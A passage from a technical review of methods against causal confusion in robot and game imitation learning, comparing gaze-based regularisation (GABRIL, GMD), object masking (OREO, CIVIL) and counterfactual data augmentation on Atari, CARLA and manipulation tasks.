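Neither search was designed for cluttered images that do not separate into clear features. OREO, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2021, groups image regions that a trained network represents similarly and hides random groups during training. The policy learns not to depend on any single object, but the method does not identify which objects matter.

A person's eyes can supply that information. In Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues' *GABRIL* (2025), an eye tracker records where the demonstrator looks. For each frame, the program makes a map of the regions the person looked at, including gaze points from slightly earlier and later frames with less weight. It compares this with a map of the regions that most strongly activate the policy's image network. Training then minimises

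imitation error + λ · (difference between the two maps)²,

where λ sets how much the gaze counts. The finished policy does not need an eye tracker.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. They trained policies on the original games and on versions that, like those of de Haan and colleagues, display a symbol showing the previous action. The table gives the average improvement over behaviour cloning in the same version.

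| Method | Original games | With misleading symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive blurring | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO with GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD with GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |

GMD uses gaze to decide which parts of the network's image representation to switch off at random. Unlike GABRIL, it also needs gaze information when the policy is in use.

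GABRIL did not fully remove the symbol's effect. In 11 of the 15 games, its policy scored lower with the symbol than plain behaviour cloning did without it. In Qbert, for example, the symbol lowered the cloned policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and GABRIL raised it only to 5,840. In UpNDown and RoadRunner, GABRIL made almost no difference when the symbol was present.

In the driving simulator CARLA, GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and 8.5% on unseen routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The researchers chose ten driving tasks with a high potential for causal confusion, but they did not control which feature misled the policy.

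The method assumes that people look at what matters and ignore the rest. It is also not designed for the copycat problem, since a policy that looks at the right car can still infer from the car's movement that the brake was already on.

In CIVIL, Dai and colleagues ask the demonstrator for more explicit guidance. The person attaches small printed markers to important objects and says what matters while demonstrating the task. A vision model finds the marked or named objects, and the program blacks out the rest of each image. The policy learns from these masked images, and some of its internal features must match the measured positions of the markers. A second image network learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the robot can work without markers or spoken guidance after training. In one study, people needed less than 15 seconds to attach the markers for a coffee-making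 task.

In a simulated test, a robot had to pick up a red block. During training the block lay on the left or right of the table, but in testing it could also lie in the middle. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded with the block in the middle, while the other methods all succeeded in less than 20% of trials. In the positions used in training, CIVIL succeeded in more than 80% of trials and the others in more than 50%.

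However, CIVIL also trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position but not with actions. These probably included blocks in the middle of the table, which would have given CIVIL position data that plain behaviour cloning lacked. The test shows that CIVIL can handle new positions of a known target. Unlike the Atari and bookshelf tests, it does not break a planted correlation, because the irrelevant objects were already placed at random during training.

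Some methods aim to learn a robust representation without human guidance. For example, DILL (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) has vision-language-action models predict a representation of the future that should stay the same when the visual setting changes.

### Comparisons on the same recordings

The contrastive method in the Atari table comes closest to a direct comparison between edited images and gaze regularisation. It makes two copies of each frame, one with the areas the person ignored blurred and the other with the areas the person looked at blurred. Training makes the network's representation of the original frame more like the first copy and less like the second. With the same recordings and gaze data, the contrastive method gained 0.6% in the games with the symbol, while GABRIL gained 27.1%. In CARLA, the contrastive method was second best.

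This is weak evidence against counterfactual data augmentation. The blurred copies shape the representation but do not serve as new examples with an action to imitate, and a blurred region does not look like a real scene with a different object in it. Dai and colleagues' comparison has a similar limitation, because the CIVIL competitor that used cropped, flipped and recoloured images did not target a known misleading feature. Recolouring can even do harm when the robot has to find a red block.

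Augmentation did better than another remedy in three of the experiments described earlier. Liu and colleagues' decoys led to more successful trials than removing the wrist camera, Feder and colleagues' matched augmentation outperformed reweighting, and Ding and colleagues' RSC-SAC outperformed robust training. Each experiment compared particular versions of these approaches on particular tasks.

None of the experiments with CUPID, de Haan's search or varied starting states compared them with counterfactual augmentation. Their scores cannot rank the approaches, because an 84% success rate on a bookshelf task and a 27.1% improvement in video games measure different things. A fair test would start from the same demonstrations and count the extra trials, gaze recordings or hours of editing that each remedy requires. The bookshelf task would suit this test well because a program could repaint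 the backgrounds while CUPID selected from the original recordings.

The remedies could also be combined. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents CUPID as a way to diagnose failures as well as select data. A designer could look at the demonstrations it ranks lowest, notice the white background they share, and repaint it. An editing program could use gaze maps or CIVIL's markers to identify which parts of an image to leave unchanged. The benefits may overlap, however, as they did when Banayeeanzade and colleagues combined two gaze methods. In the games with the misleading symbol, GMD gained 17.9% and GABRIL 27.1%, but the two together gained only 32.7%.
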